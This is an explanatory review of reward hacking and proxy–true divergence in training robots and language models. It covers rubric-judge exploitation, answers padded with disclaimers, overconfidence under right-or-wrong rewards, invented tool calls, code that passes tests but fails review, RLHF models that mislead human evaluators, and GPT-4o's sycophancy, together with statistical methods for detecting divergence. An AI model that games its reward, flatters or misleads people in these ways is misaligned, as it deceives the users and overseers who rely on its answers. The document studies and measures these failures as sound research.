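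A KL penalty also gives less protection if the reward can be wildly wrong. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that when the reward's errors have heavy tails, meaning that enormous errors are not rare enough, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high penalised reward with almost no true improvement. For example, an output might have a one-in-a-billion chance under the starting policy and a mistaken reward of one million. Raising its probability to one in a thousand adds about 1,000 to the average reward but only about 0.013 to the KL divergence. The other 999 outputs in a thousand are as good as before, so the policy's true quality barely changes. A reward that always lies between 0 and 1, such as Robometer's, cannot fail this way.

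Besides rising and then falling, the true reward can improve steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, according to Wahi's summary of an analysis of best-of-$n$ sampling by Khalaf and colleagues (2025).

### When a flawed reward does no harm

The simplest harmless error is a constant. If a reward model scores every answer two points too high, every exponential weight grows by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by the total. The error can differ between prompts, as long as it is the same for all answers to a given prompt. A reward model can therefore be badly calibrated and still lead to exactly the right policy.

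Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort reward errors by their effect on training and find two kinds that usually do little damage. The first is a wrong score that is still below the starting policy's average reward. Training generally moves away from such outputs anyway, though the error does cause harm if the output was actually the best one. The second is a wrong score for an output that the starting policy is very unlikely to produce. This protection weakens with longer training, because the bound they prove then requires the output to be rarer.

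Some reward errors even help training. In the simplest version of the model, the upward push on an output equals its probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. Suppose 60% of the programs a policy writes are partly correct, with a true value of 0.5, 1% are fully correct, with a value of 1, and the rest have a value of 0. If the reward matches these values, the average is 0.31, so the push is 0.114 towards partly correct programs and only 0.007 towards fully correct ones. Training can then get stuck on mediocre work for a long time. If the reward wrongly gives partly correct programs nothing, the push towards them turns negative and the push towards fully correct programs rises to about 0.010.

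The proofs assume a much simpler model than a neural network, with a single prompt and exact calculations instead of samples. Shang and colleagues also built measures of reward-model quality that weight errors by their likely harm. These measures typically predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

The effect of imitation also depends on how the designers define success. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that a policy cannot lower its success rate by exactly imitating its own truly successful attempts. If the designers use a proxy for success, the first-order gain depends on the product of how sharply the proxy separates good actions from bad ones and how well it correlates with the true objective. A negative correlation makes the policy worse. This may have happened when Roussel fine-tuned a Wordle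 model on its own highest-scoring games.

A stricter definition of success can help up to a point. Russo gives an example with 100 options. One reliably pays around 0.9, and the rest average 0.5 but often pay close to 0 or 1. If success means a payment above 0.8, the reliable option succeeds about 92% of the time and a typical volatile one about 30%, so imitating successes shifts the policy towards the reliable option. If success means more than 0.99, those figures become about 1.5% and 6%, and imitation shifts the policy towards the volatile options, which pay less on average.

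### Checking a reward before training

Since the tilt depends only on the starting policy and the reward, a developer can check the reward before training. Luo and colleagues suggest collecting one set of attempts from the starting policy, labelling each as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scoring them all with the proposed reward. The reward fails the check if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with. The check took 120 to 512 attempts in their experiments, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

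The check was right in all nine full training studies, predicting more wrong-object failures in five of them and not in the other four. Luo and colleagues made seven of these predictions before training. Nine out of nine is weaker evidence than it sounds, though, because the studies are closely related, with only two tasks and two underlying reward models, Robometer and RoboReward-8B.

When a reward fails the check, the developer has to change it. Luo and colleagues removed the credit that Robometer gave for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, they restored the simulator's state at each of the eight camera frames, put every object that the instruction did not name back where it had started, and rendered the frame again. Robometer then scored the altered frames. For an attempt that had opened only the upper drawer, these frames showed a robot arm and an unchanged cabinet.

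| Reward on the drawer task | Mean for wrong-object failures | Mean for successes | Overall mean | Change in wrong-object failures after training | Change in success after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Robometer | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.32 | +10.9 | +10.2 |
| Re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.27 | +1.9 | +14.1 |

Wrong-object failures now scored below the overall mean, and training no longer made them measurably more common. The policies did about as well as those trained on true completion. On the physical robot, wrong-object failures occurred in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies, and the success rate was almost the same. In the stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had reached 69%, they fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%.

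Two controls help explain why this worked. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back left the problem in place on both tasks, so the reset was responsible, not the new images. Giving zero reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than a millimetre reduced success from 88 to 25 of the 512 drawer attempts, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer and would have received no reward.

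Another remedy was to train a classifier on the simulator's labels and use its estimate of success as the reward. From the second starting policy, this raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Unlike re-rendering, the classifier needs labelled examples.

Both the check and the repair require the developer to know what could go wrong. The check covers only the kinds of failure someone has thought to label, and it can't assess a failure that the starting policy never produces. It also predicts only the direction of a change under weak optimisation, not the size. Re-rendering needs a simulator that can restore earlier states, and it works here because the undeserved reward came from something easy to undo. If a chat assistant wins approval by sounding confident, it is much less clear what a developer would restore.

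## Evidence from language models and coding agents

Luo and colleagues could return a drawer to its starting position and score the picture again, but researchers can't reset a written answer this way. Those who train language models usually test a reward by grading the same answers with a different method. Some of these comparisons clearly show proxy–true divergence, while others show only that two measures disagree.

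### Rubric rewards with a weak judge

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on medical and science questions using GRPO and their weighted rubric reward. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with a panel of stronger models on 92% of the criteria.

The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which come from three companies. It graded the same answers against the same rubrics but was not used in training, so any difference between its score and the reward came from the judge.

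With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward rose almost to the end of training. The panel's score for medical answers rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 350, then fell to 0.360 by step 450. On this measure, the last 100 steps pass the sign test for divergence, but the full run does not.

HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, gave similar results. The scores below come from the same 1,000 questions at each step.

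| Training step | HealthBench score, GPT-4o-mini as judge | HealthBench score, GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak judge, the policy lost about a fifth of its gain after step 200. (The paper's text gives the loss as 25%, but its scores work out to 19%.) With the strong judge, the policy kept nearly all of its gain.

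To see what the policy was learning at each stage, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met. They defined the exploitation rate as

$$\frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}.$$

With GPT-4o-mini, this rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini, so using a larger policy did not prevent it.

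The exploitation rate helps to explain a decline in quality, but the panel's total score is better evidence that one has occurred. The exploitation rate can be high even when answers aren't getting worse. If the panel rejects 65% of the new credits, the other 35% may still be real improvements. The rate can also rise because the policy has run out of easy improvements, so the judge's mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits. And it doesn't count criteria that the policy used to meet and no longer does.

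The judges' mistakes were mostly ordinary. In 36% of the 53,447 mistakes, the judge gave full credit for meeting part of a requirement, such as naming two symptoms when the criterion asked for three. In another 35%, it credited something the answer had only implied. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same.

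### A strong judge and an incomplete rubric

The divergence persisted with a better judge because the rubrics themselves were incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with those from the starting policy. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4% when it judged without it.

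The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Starting policy | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubric reward rose and the share of criteria met rose from about 29% to 43%, but the overall rating fell below its starting level, which is proxy–true divergence. It fell in all four runs, including the weak-judge runs that looked like real improvements when the panel used the rubric. The drop was smaller with the strong judge than with the weak one, at 0.95 instead of 2.26 on medical questions and 0.31 instead of 1.65 on science questions.

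The likely cause is that listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing everything it should avoid. About 90% of the rubric weight went to criteria that rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% to criteria that penalised errors or unwanted material. Over training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 28% to 43%, while its pass rate on the penalty criteria fell from 52% to 50%. The share of safety-disclaimer criteria that it met rose from 26% to 60%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

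Factual correctness may have fallen because the policy made more claims, rather than because a larger share of them were false. The judges' instructions tied that rating to the number of false claims, so an answer with three times as many claims gets a lower rating even if the same share of them is false. For a given prompt, answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of false claims.

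The judges also had instructions to rank a short, accurate answer above a long list with several errors. That rule is reasonable for medical advice, but some of the fall in the overall rating comes from how it treats length. A doctor who wants a thorough list to check might prefer the trained policy. On HealthBench questions, where answers grew less, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. Each configuration had only one training run.

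### A warning signal from the policy itself

Checking every answer with three leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues tested a cheaper signal that needs no outside judge. This signal, the self-internalisation gap, compares how the policy answers with and without access to the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in view. The researchers then calculate how probable those answers are under the same policy with and without the rubric:

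$$\Delta = \text{average}\left[\frac{\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)}{\text{length of } y}\right],$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $C$ is the rubric and $y$ is the answer. The gap is normally negative. A value of −0.4 means that, by geometric average, each word or word fragment is about two-thirds as probable without the rubric. If $\Delta$ moves towards zero, the policy has learned to write without the rubric much as it would with it.

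This can work because the policy was already good at following a rubric it could see. When shown the criteria, even the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel on medical questions, twice what any trained policy in the weak-judge run scored without them. Those answers are therefore a good and fairly stable target. When GPT-4o-mini's mistakes began to dominate training, the policy stopped moving towards that target and the gap stopped closing.

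In all four runs, the gap had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training, but the benefit was modest. Across three model sizes on medical questions, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training reward's peak.

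The signal also can't detect a faulty rubric, since the rubric defines its target. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though the rubric-free judges rated the final policy worse than the starting policy.

### Tool calls that are nearly right

In the Wordle experiment, the pass rate rose while the graded score fell. *SLCA-GRPO* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with ToolPO, a rival method tested for comparison. The paper's experiments trained language models to answer requests by calling software tools, such as one that looks up an order.

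ToolPO based its reward on a language model's verdict on whether the response had solved the request and on how well the tool calls matched a reference solution. The evaluation used a separate process score from 0 to 1, which gave 0.10 for valid format, 0.25 for the right tools, 0.15 for the right argument names, 0.20 for the right argument values and 0.30 for making the right number of calls at the first step. An attempt counted as a strict success if it scored at least 0.9.

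In the training run that Zhan and colleagues plotted, the judge's verdicts improved from 0.24 to 0.50. Averaged over three runs, the process score rose from 0.740 to 0.837, but strict success fell from 65.0% to 51.3%. Because the graded score rose, this isn't divergence on that measure, but a developer who cared about fully correct calls would still have a worse model.

Zhan and colleagues attribute the fall to the process score levelling off at about 0.84, below the cut-off. That can't be the whole explanation, because the starting policy had a lower average score and passed more often. Training must have changed the distribution of scores, replacing very bad attempts with mediocre ones and reducing the number of excellent ones. Every success scores between 0.9 and 1, so the starting policy's failures averaged at most 0.44 and the trained policy's at least 0.67.

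Small mistakes can make an attempt miss the cut-off. An attempt whose only mistake is in the argument values scores 0.80, and one whose only mistake is the number of initial calls scores 0.70. Whether these attempts deserve most of the credit depends on the task, since a travel assistant that calls the right booking tool with the wrong date has not done 80% of the job.

Strict matching can also undervalue valid alternatives, and Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their process score can do this. In one of their examples, a user asks where an order is. The reference solution calls a tool for the order's status, but the model calls one for the order's history and still finds the right delivery time.

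The same method did much more damage to the 7-billion-parameter model, whose strict success fell from 72% to 20% as it increasingly opened tool calls without closing them. Replacing the judge's verdict with a fixed rule that checked the calls against the reference raised final strict success to 77%, so the judge caused the collapse. The rule was not tried on the 3-billion-parameter model, so the cause of its smaller decline is unclear.

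### Right answers and misplaced confidence

A reward that checks only the final answer gives "I don't know" a score no higher than a confident mistake. The work can therefore get worse in a way that accuracy doesn't measure, because the model stops reliably showing users when to doubt it.

A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The Brier score measures both calibration and accuracy. It is the average of $(q-a)^2$, where $q$ is the stated confidence and $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A wrong answer scores 0.81 if given with 90% confidence and 0.04 if given with 20% confidence.

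In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They trained one model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, and another on maths problems. They then asked each model to state its confidence, both on the kind of question it had trained on and on other datasets.

| Training questions | Test questions | Accuracy, before → after | Brier score, before → after |
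|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.41 → 0.46 |
| Maths | Maths | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.40 → 0.28 |
| Maths | Five other sets | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.46 → 0.49 |

The graded score improved on familiar questions. On unfamiliar ones, accuracy rose slightly but the Brier score got slightly worse, which is proxy–true divergence.

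Even on familiar questions, scores improved only because the models made fewer mistakes, not because they got better at judging how confident to be. A model that always reports 100% confidence has a Brier score equal to its error rate. After training on HotpotQA, the model was wrong 37% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.37. In the other trained results, the Brier score is within about 0.015 of the error rate. The trained models were therefore reporting near-certainty on almost every answer.

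Damani and colleagues fixed this by adding the Brier score to the reward:

$$R = a - (q-a)^2.$$

Suppose the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The expected reward is then

$$p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2,$$

which is highest when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. At that point the reward is $p^2$, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Rewarding calibration alone would be dangerous, because a model could give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence and get a perfect score. Under the combined reward, that trick earns nothing.

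With the new reward, accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.1%, almost as high as before, and the Brier score fell to 0.21. On the six other datasets, accuracy was 56.2% and the Brier score was also 0.21. The overconfidence therefore came from the old reward, and a model can learn to answer correctly without becoming overconfident.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results for the newer Qwen3-8B. GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward raised average accuracy on five maths tests from 49.0% to 60.4%. The paper measures confidence as the probability the model gave to its own response. The expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, improved from 0.311 to 0.248. But a version covering only the groups where confidence exceeded accuracy worsened from 0.312 to 0.362.

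These two results can both be true, but the second needs careful interpretation. The paper's formula for it adds up only some of the terms in the ordinary error, so its result can't exceed the ordinary error. The reported figure is probably an average over only the overconfident answers. When the model stated its confidence in words instead, both errors fell.

A third statistic, the AUROC, fell more consistently. It is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so at 0.5 confidence doesn't distinguish them. It fell in all four of Damani's comparisons and in Ma's maths averages for both kinds of confidence, from 0.796 to 0.749 and from 0.609 to 0.532. However, it rose on all three of Ma's coding tests, so training on right-or-wrong rewards doesn't always make confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

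Ma and colleagues argue that a right-or-wrong reward inherently pushes a model to put all its probability on one response. Their proof doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A policy that spreads its probability over several correct responses earns as much reward as one that always gives the same correct response, so the reward allows this collapse but doesn't require it.

They also found that Damani's combined reward lowered accuracy on the maths tests. When both models stated their confidence, the one trained with the combined reward averaged 56.5%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary GRPO. Their alternative applies the accuracy reward only to the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward only to the stated confidence. It reached 60.8% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.128. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also reports improvements in both accuracy and calibration, on maths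 and code. Its method uses the relative probability of two reserved symbols as the confidence.

### Guessing when the model should abstain

Common benchmarks encourage the same behaviour as these rewards. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed the tests on popular leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gave minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

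OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article about this work, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the other model. But if a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −$k$, the other model scores higher whenever $k$ is more than 2/49, or about 0.04. Anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least a twentieth as much harm as a right answer does good should therefore prefer the other model. With $k=1$, both models score lower than one that always abstains.

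The comparison shows that giving errors a small weight can reverse a ranking based on accuracy. Because it involves two different models, it doesn't show the effect of any training run.

The same scoring rule can serve as a training reward. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is $p - k(1-p)$, so it should answer only if $p$ exceeds $k/(1+k)$, which is 50% when $k=1$ and 75% when $k=3$. *CalibraRL* (2026) describes an earlier method, TruthRL, that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and treats abstentions as neutral.

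A neutral score treats every abstention alike, including those on questions the model could have answered. *CalibraRL* therefore estimates the model's accuracy from repeated attempts and rewards abstaining according to the probability that this accuracy is below a threshold. If the threshold is 50% and every level of accuracy was equally likely beforehand, one correct answer in eight attempts gives a probability of about 98%, so abstaining makes sense. Five correct answers give a probability of about 25%.

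Failure to abstain can also spread to tasks outside the training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) summarises experiments by Yin and colleagues in which models received requests for which no suitable tool existed. Reinforcement learning for reasoning made models more likely to invent or misuse a tool, and this problem grew as the training reward rose. It appeared even when models were trained only on school-level maths. One attempted remedy reduced these errors only by making the model less useful.

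### Code that passes the tests

Whether a project's maintainers would accept a change is an unusually practical measure of quality in coding. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a comparison of that measure with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models try to fix real problems in open-source software. A patch succeeds on the benchmark if it passes a set of tests.

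Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They decided whether to accept each patch or request changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. For its main analysis, METR had them review only patches that had passed the tests and counted the rest as rejected.

Maintainers are also inconsistent, so METR had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get a corrected score of 50%.

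After this correction, acceptance rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below test-pass rates, compared with 34.9 points without it. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the correction.

The correction assumes that maintainers reject acceptable AI patches as often as they reject acceptable human ones. It also relies on only 47 human patches, so their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the corrected gap between roughly 16 and 30 points. METR's intervals leave out this uncertainty, but a substantial gap remains across the whole range.

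METR compared finished models, not the same model before and after a training run, so its results do not show that training made the models' code worse. Maintainer acceptance also improved from older models to newer ones, although perhaps more slowly than test results. Much of the progress from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus was a shift from patches that failed the tests to patches whose only fault was poor code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on code quality.

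So acceptance lagged behind the pass rate but did not fall. The gap may also overstate the models' limits, because each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, which a human contributor would usually have.

### When people are the judges

Human approval can diverge from quality too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on rewards meant to reflect human judgement, then gave people a few minutes to check each answer. People approved of the trained models' answers more often, although the answers were correct only about as often as before. The main damage was to evaluators' ability to notice mistakes, as the share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems.

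In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped weaken the main reward that had been keeping flattery in check. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery. We can't apply the sign test to this case without before-and-after scores.

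### What a panel of judges can fix

Developers often choose a judge by testing it on the starting policy's answers. That test can overstate how reliable the judge will be later, because training makes the answers the judge overrates more common.

A panel of varied judges helps when its members make different mistakes. If three judges each wrongly accept 20% of bad answers, and their errors are independent, fewer than 1% of bad answers will be accepted by all three. If they all wrongly accept the same answers, the figure remains 20%. Using models from different companies makes independence more plausible but doesn't guarantee it, since the models may have learned from similar data and may all favor long or confident-sounding answers.

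The panel in Mahmoud's study shows how hard this is to check. Each member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. When the researchers compared them with human experts on separate sets of medical and science answers, the members scored between 79 and 81 on macro-F1, a scale up to 100 that gives passes and fails equal weight. GPT-4o-mini scored about 75 and the strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, about 80, so the panel didn't match the experts noticeably better than the strong judge did. Agreement rates and macro-F1 scores aren't directly comparable, and experts also disagree with one another, but the close agreement within the panel clearly doesn't measure its accuracy.

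Adding judges also can't fix a flaw in the question they are all given. The same three models favoured the trained medical policy when they graded with the rubric, and the starting policy when they graded without it. Among prompts where both methods produced a clear winner by majority vote, the winner was the same on only 28%.

The natural way to check a panel's grades is to compare them with those of human experts, but the comparison has to include responses from the trained policy. The expert comparison in Mahmoud's study used responses from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so it did not test whether the panel could overrate responses from a policy trained for hundreds of steps to score well with a judge.

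## Measuring the divergence with paired evaluations

A small fall in the graded score, such as HL5's fall of 0.038 over 200 Wordle games, may be luck even if the judge is perfectly reliable. A paired evaluation reduces the role of luck by testing both policies on the same instances and analysing the difference in score on each one.

### Why shared instances help

Suppose two policies play the same 40 secret words, half of them easy and half hard. The starting policy scores 0.40 on every easy word and 0.10 on every hard one, while the trained policy scores 0.35 and 0.05. If we compare only the averages, 0.25 and 0.20, the wide spread between easy and hard words adds to the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate). The gap is then only about 1.5 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about two. Subtracting the scores word by word removes this spread, because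 every difference is −0.05.

In general, if $g_i$ and $g_i'$ are the two policies' scores on instance $i$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(g' - g) = \mathrm{Var}(g') + \mathrm{Var}(g) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(g', g).$$

The covariance is positive when both policies tend to score lower on the same instances. If the policies attempt different instances, there is no covariance term to subtract. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore recommends the paired analysis whenever two models have answered the same questions, since it requires no extra data.

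If both policies' scores have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference, which is worth as much as doubling the number of instances. (Miller's worked example of this case gives a reduction of only a third, but that is an arithmetical slip. Two variances of 1/12 and a covariance of 1/24 leave 1/12, not 1/9.)

Pairing cannot remove the luck in a policy's own choices, which Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls prediction noise. Wang calls the variation that comes from the choice of questions data noise. If each policy attempts every instance $K$ times, the variance of the average difference over $n$ instances is

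$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_1^2}{K}\right],$$

where $\omega^2$ is the variance of the true differences between instances, and $\sigma_0^2$ and $\sigma_1^2$ are the two policies' average prediction variances. Pairing shrinks the first term and repeated attempts shrink the second.

Wang measured both kinds of noise across more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that prediction noise was usually the larger of the two in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 percentage points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison. Pairing lowers that threshold to 8 points, and adding repeated attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4. All of Wang's data came from tests of correctness, so the balance between the two kinds of noise could be different for graded scores.

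### Testing the three scores

For the proxy reward and the graded score, the calculation starts from the difference $d_i = g_i' - g_i$ on each instance. The average difference $\bar d$ has the paired standard error

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - \bar d)^2},$$

and the 95% confidence interval is $\bar d \pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$. If there are several attempts per instance, their average counts as a single score. Treating them as separate instances would make the result look more certain than it is.

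The standard error should also account for related instances. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error of one model's score was about three times as large. The corrected calculation treats each passage as the unit, adding up the deviations within it before squaring them.

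Success is a yes-or-no outcome, so only the flips matter. If $b$ instances are newly solved and $c$ are newly lost, McNemar's test uses

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}.$$

With no real change, a flip is equally likely to go either way, and $z$ lies beyond ±1.96 about 5% of the time. An exact calculation is better when there are few flips. For example, eight newly solved instances and two newly lost ones are not clear evidence of progress, because ten fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 11% of the time.

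HL5 solved 23 more words than the starting policy. If the two policies' results were independent, about 98 of the 200 words would flip, which gives a $z$ of 2.3. Bringing $z$ below 1.96 would take more than 137 flips, which could happen only if the policies tended to succeed on different words. The rise in the success rate is therefore probably real.

The paired bootstrap is an alternative for graded scores. A program draws $n$ instances at random from the evaluation, allowing repeats, and keeps both policies' scores for each instance together. It calculates the average difference, repeats this several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For a simple average, this gives almost the same interval as the standard error, and Miller considers it unnecessary there. The bootstrap is more useful for a ratio such as the break-even weight, whose standard error has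 no simple formula.

### How many instances a test needs

Before running an evaluation, a developer can estimate how many instances it needs. Miller's formula is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_0^2/K_0 + \sigma_1^2/K_1\right)}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting and $K_0$ and $K_1$ are the numbers of attempts per instance. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $\delta$, the first factor is about 7.85.

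Miller calculates that, with no prediction noise, an evaluation needs 969 questions to detect a difference of 0.03. With the corrected variance of 1/12, it needs about 727. In both cases, halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of questions.

Each extra attempt at a question reduces the variance by less than the one before. In another of Miller's examples, with a single model and questions of evenly spread difficulty, two attempts per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two-thirds.

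### A protocol for detecting divergence

The following steps put these methods together.

1. Choose the instances and save the list before evaluating any policy.
2. Draw the instances, and any other starting conditions, from a random stream that the policies' own actions cannot affect.
3. Run each policy with the settings that its users will have.
4. Calculate the proxy reward, success and graded score from the same outputs.
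5. Sample each instance several times with each policy, and average the attempts before testing.
6. Repeat the training with several random seeds.
7. Write down the test, and the smallest fall that would matter, before looking at the results.
8. Report divergence only if the interval for the proxy reward lies entirely above zero and the interval for the graded score lies entirely below it.

The third step rules out lowering a language model's temperature to reduce noise. A lower temperature makes the model's answers less random, but Miller advises against it because it changes the policy under test and can increase the noise that remains. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, every chance becomes either 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples.

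Several training seeds are necessary because a paired standard error describes only the policies tested. It can show that one trained policy is worse than its starting policy, but another run of the same recipe might turn out differently. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed and found that significant differences occurred more often than chance would produce on one question set, NQ, and less often on another, HellaSwag.

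A test of the recipe should count each run as one observation. The multiplier for a 95% interval is then 2.78 for five runs, 4.30 for three and 12.7 for two, instead of 1.96. Luo and colleagues had enough runs to do this in the drawer experiment, where they trained five policies on Robometer's score.

A minimum size for differences that matter is useful because a large enough evaluation can detect a trivial one. With enough attempts, a model that succeeds 61% of the time on every question is significantly better than one that succeeds 60% of the time, though few users would notice. The minimum also helps when a developer finds no significant fall, since that result alone doesn't show that nothing is wrong. If a fall of 0.02 would matter, the developer can rule it out only when the whole confidence interval for the change in the graded score lies above −0.02.

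If both intervals must pass, no further correction is needed for running two tests. When there is no divergence, either the proxy has not risen or the graded score has not fallen. The test for the change that did not happen will wrongly pass at most 2.5% of the time, so both tests will pass together no more often than that.

A developer can also check the whole procedure by comparing the starting policy with itself, using fresh samples. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test. If the procedure often finds a difference where none exists, its error bars are too small. The same paper cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If standard errors are half their proper size, a nominal 5% false-alarm rate becomes about 33%. According to *evalci* (2026),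 which describes a software library for paired comparisons, two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

### The policy that did not replicate

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* shows how easily an experimenter can get the second step of the protocol wrong. Roussel gave every policy the same random seed, expecting them all to face the same secret words. However, a single random generator chose both the secret words and the policies' guesses. If one policy finished its first game in four turns and another took six, the slower one had used more random numbers, so their secret words could differ from the second game onwards.

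Under this faulty set-up, Roussel tested HL, the first student of the teacher that farmed yellow tiles for four turns. HL solved 76.7% of its games and had a high proxy score, but its graded score was 0.051 below the starting policy's. HL passed Gate 2, the project's test for a hacked policy.

Roussel then fixed the fault by drawing the secret words separately. At about the same time, it emerged that HL's weights had never been saved, because Roussel's Google Drive was nearly full. Roussel had to train the policy again from the same recipe, and its graded score differed from the starting policy's by only −0.002. A third run gave a difference of +0.002. Roussel withdrew the claim that HL was hacked, though the first result might well have stood if the weights had been saved.

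The original result was not very strong. The reported success rates are consistent with an evaluation of 150 games, which would give a 95% margin of error of about ±0.05. Because the weights are gone, nobody can replay HL itself on the shared words. The fall may have come from an unlucky set of words, unlucky guesses, or a training run that really was slightly worse.

The repeats also have wide margins of error. Unless pairing removed much of the noise, even the two together cannot exclude a fall of 0.02 or 0.03. They are good evidence that −0.051 overstated the fall, but weaker evidence that the recipe has no effect.

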